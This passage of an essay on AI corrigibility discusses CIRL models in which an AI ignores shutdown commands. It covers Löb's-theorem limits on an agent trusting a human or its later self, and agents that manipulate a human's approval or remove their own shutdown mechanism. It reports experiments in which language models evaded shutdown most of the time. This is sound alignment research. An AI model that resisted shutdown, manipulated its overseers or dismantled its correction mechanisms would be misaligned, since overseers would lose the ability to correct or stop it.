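Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, calculates how much harm a wrong model can do. In his game, a safe action is worth 1. A risky one is worth 2 or −50 with equal probability, and the human knows which. With probability 0.1, a programming error has reversed a sign, so that the AI expects 54 where the human would lose 50. The AI doesn't know about the error, so it takes the risky action whatever she recommends, and ignores her instruction to shut down. The error is present and the risky action is bad with probability 0.05, which contributes 0.05 × (−50) =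 −2.5 to the expected value, and no strategy of hers can make up for this loss. If the designers hard-code the AI to shut down on command, she can get an expected value of 0.9. But if the AI can avoid the situation in which the command works, the human is again exposed to the loss.

When decisions repeat, a robot can have reason to ignore an off command even if its model contains no errors. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* describes a robot with 100 rounds to play and two possible actions. If the human switches it off after it proposes the first action, the robot learns that this action is bad but that the other might be good, so it ignores the command and proposes the other in the next round. Giving the human a third answer, "wait", solves this problem. If she says "off" when she could have said "wait", a robot that considers her rational can infer that the other action isn't worth taking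 either. The post also finds that a fully informed robot facing a perfect human is indifferent between asking and acting. Even a small penalty for asking would then make it act without asking.

### Where Löb's theorem comes back in

An agent that acts on proofs can trust a human in a way it can't trust itself. If h(A) means "the human approves the claim A", the agent can adopt h(A) → A as an axiom for every claim A. On their own, these axioms can't make a consistent theory inconsistent, since they would all be true of a human who approves nothing. They may still be false of the actual human, but that is an ordinary factual risk. Löb's theorem doesn't apply here because h(A) is a claim about a person, unlike □A, which is a claim about the agent's own proofs.

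The same problem arises if the agent can prove that the human approves everything its theory proves (□A → h(A)), for example because she checks claims by running the agent's own theorem prover. Combined with the assumption that whatever she approves is true (h(A) → A), this gives □A → A for every A, so by Löb's theorem the agent can prove anything. A human who relies on the agent's proofs therefore can't give it an independent reason to trust them.

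The difficulty can also come from the controller's later self. Suppose the human will answer tomorrow morning. She can give only two answers, so today's controller can check in advance what its program will do after each, as it did with the two test results. But suppose its later self may disconnect the human whenever it finds a proof that doing so is at least as good as waiting for her. Today's controller can't prove that such a proof would be right, so it can't prove that asking her is good enough. It can avoid this only by verifying the later self's conduct some other way, or by fixing tomorrow's response now.

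A probabilistic controller can instead estimate how often its later self will misread the human's answer. If the human errs with probability e and the later self independently misreads her with probability d, the controller does the wrong thing when exactly one of these errors occurs, so deferring is worth 6 − 10(e + d − 2ed). With both probabilities at 0.3, this is 1.8, which is worse than installing at once. Deferring would still be better if only one of the two errors were possible.

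Some evidence suggests that machines do misread shutdown instructions. Thorstad reviews an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen language models a list of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 evaded the shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. A team at Google DeepMind later found that three leading models stopped resisting entirely once the instructions explained that the way to shut down was to keep asking for the next problem. Unclear instructions can't explain all the resistance, since in the original experiment Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time after being told to allow the shutdown even if this interrupted its task.

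### Trusting a human and trusting a later self

Demski and colleagues suggest extending their notion of trust from later selves to humans. An agent that doesn't want to change what a human will do accepts her correction and doesn't try to manipulate her. If the controller could persuade the human to approve the update regardless of its merits, doing so would be worth 2, the same as disabling the switch. So the controller leaves her judgment alone if e is below 0.4, the same condition as before.

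The theorem about later selves doesn't apply to deferring to a human, however, because it requires the agent to be certain that the later choice will maximise the agent's own expected utility under its current prior. A human is worth asking because she knows things that aren't in that prior, and she may also want different things from the agent.

Total trust suits a human better, because it allows an expert whose opinions differ from the agent's. But an agent that totally trusts a human may still prefer to hear her opinion and then decide for itself, as the client of the slightly overconfident forecaster did. An AI that questions a human thoroughly and then bypasses her is acting on the same preference. This problem doesn't arise with a later self, because the self that learns the answer also acts on it. The agent can also edit a later self to correct a known fault, but if it adjusts a human's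 judgment in the same way, it is no longer accepting correction from her.

Several recent proposals try to make deference independent of what the agent still expects to learn. Benavoli and colleagues give the shutdown instruction strict priority over the task, so that no gain on the task can outweigh it. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes a way to convert any goal, even one unrelated to human utility, into one under which the agent accepts updates.

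These arrangements also have to survive self-modification. One of Soares and colleagues' original requirements for an agent that accepts correction was that it preserve its programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down as it changes. Carey gives an example of an agent that fails to do this. Its designers reward it as much for shutting down as it expects to get by continuing, so that it has no reason to resist. But if it can gain even slightly by reusing the parts of its shutdown mechanism, it removes the mechanism before anyone presses the button. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) therefore requires every successor to respect shutdown commands too, and proves a limit on the probability of a violation for agents that create other agents. The limit depends on how accurately the system has learned its safety values and how well it plans, so an agent that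 rewrites either part while waiting for a human's answer has to establish both again for the version that receives it.
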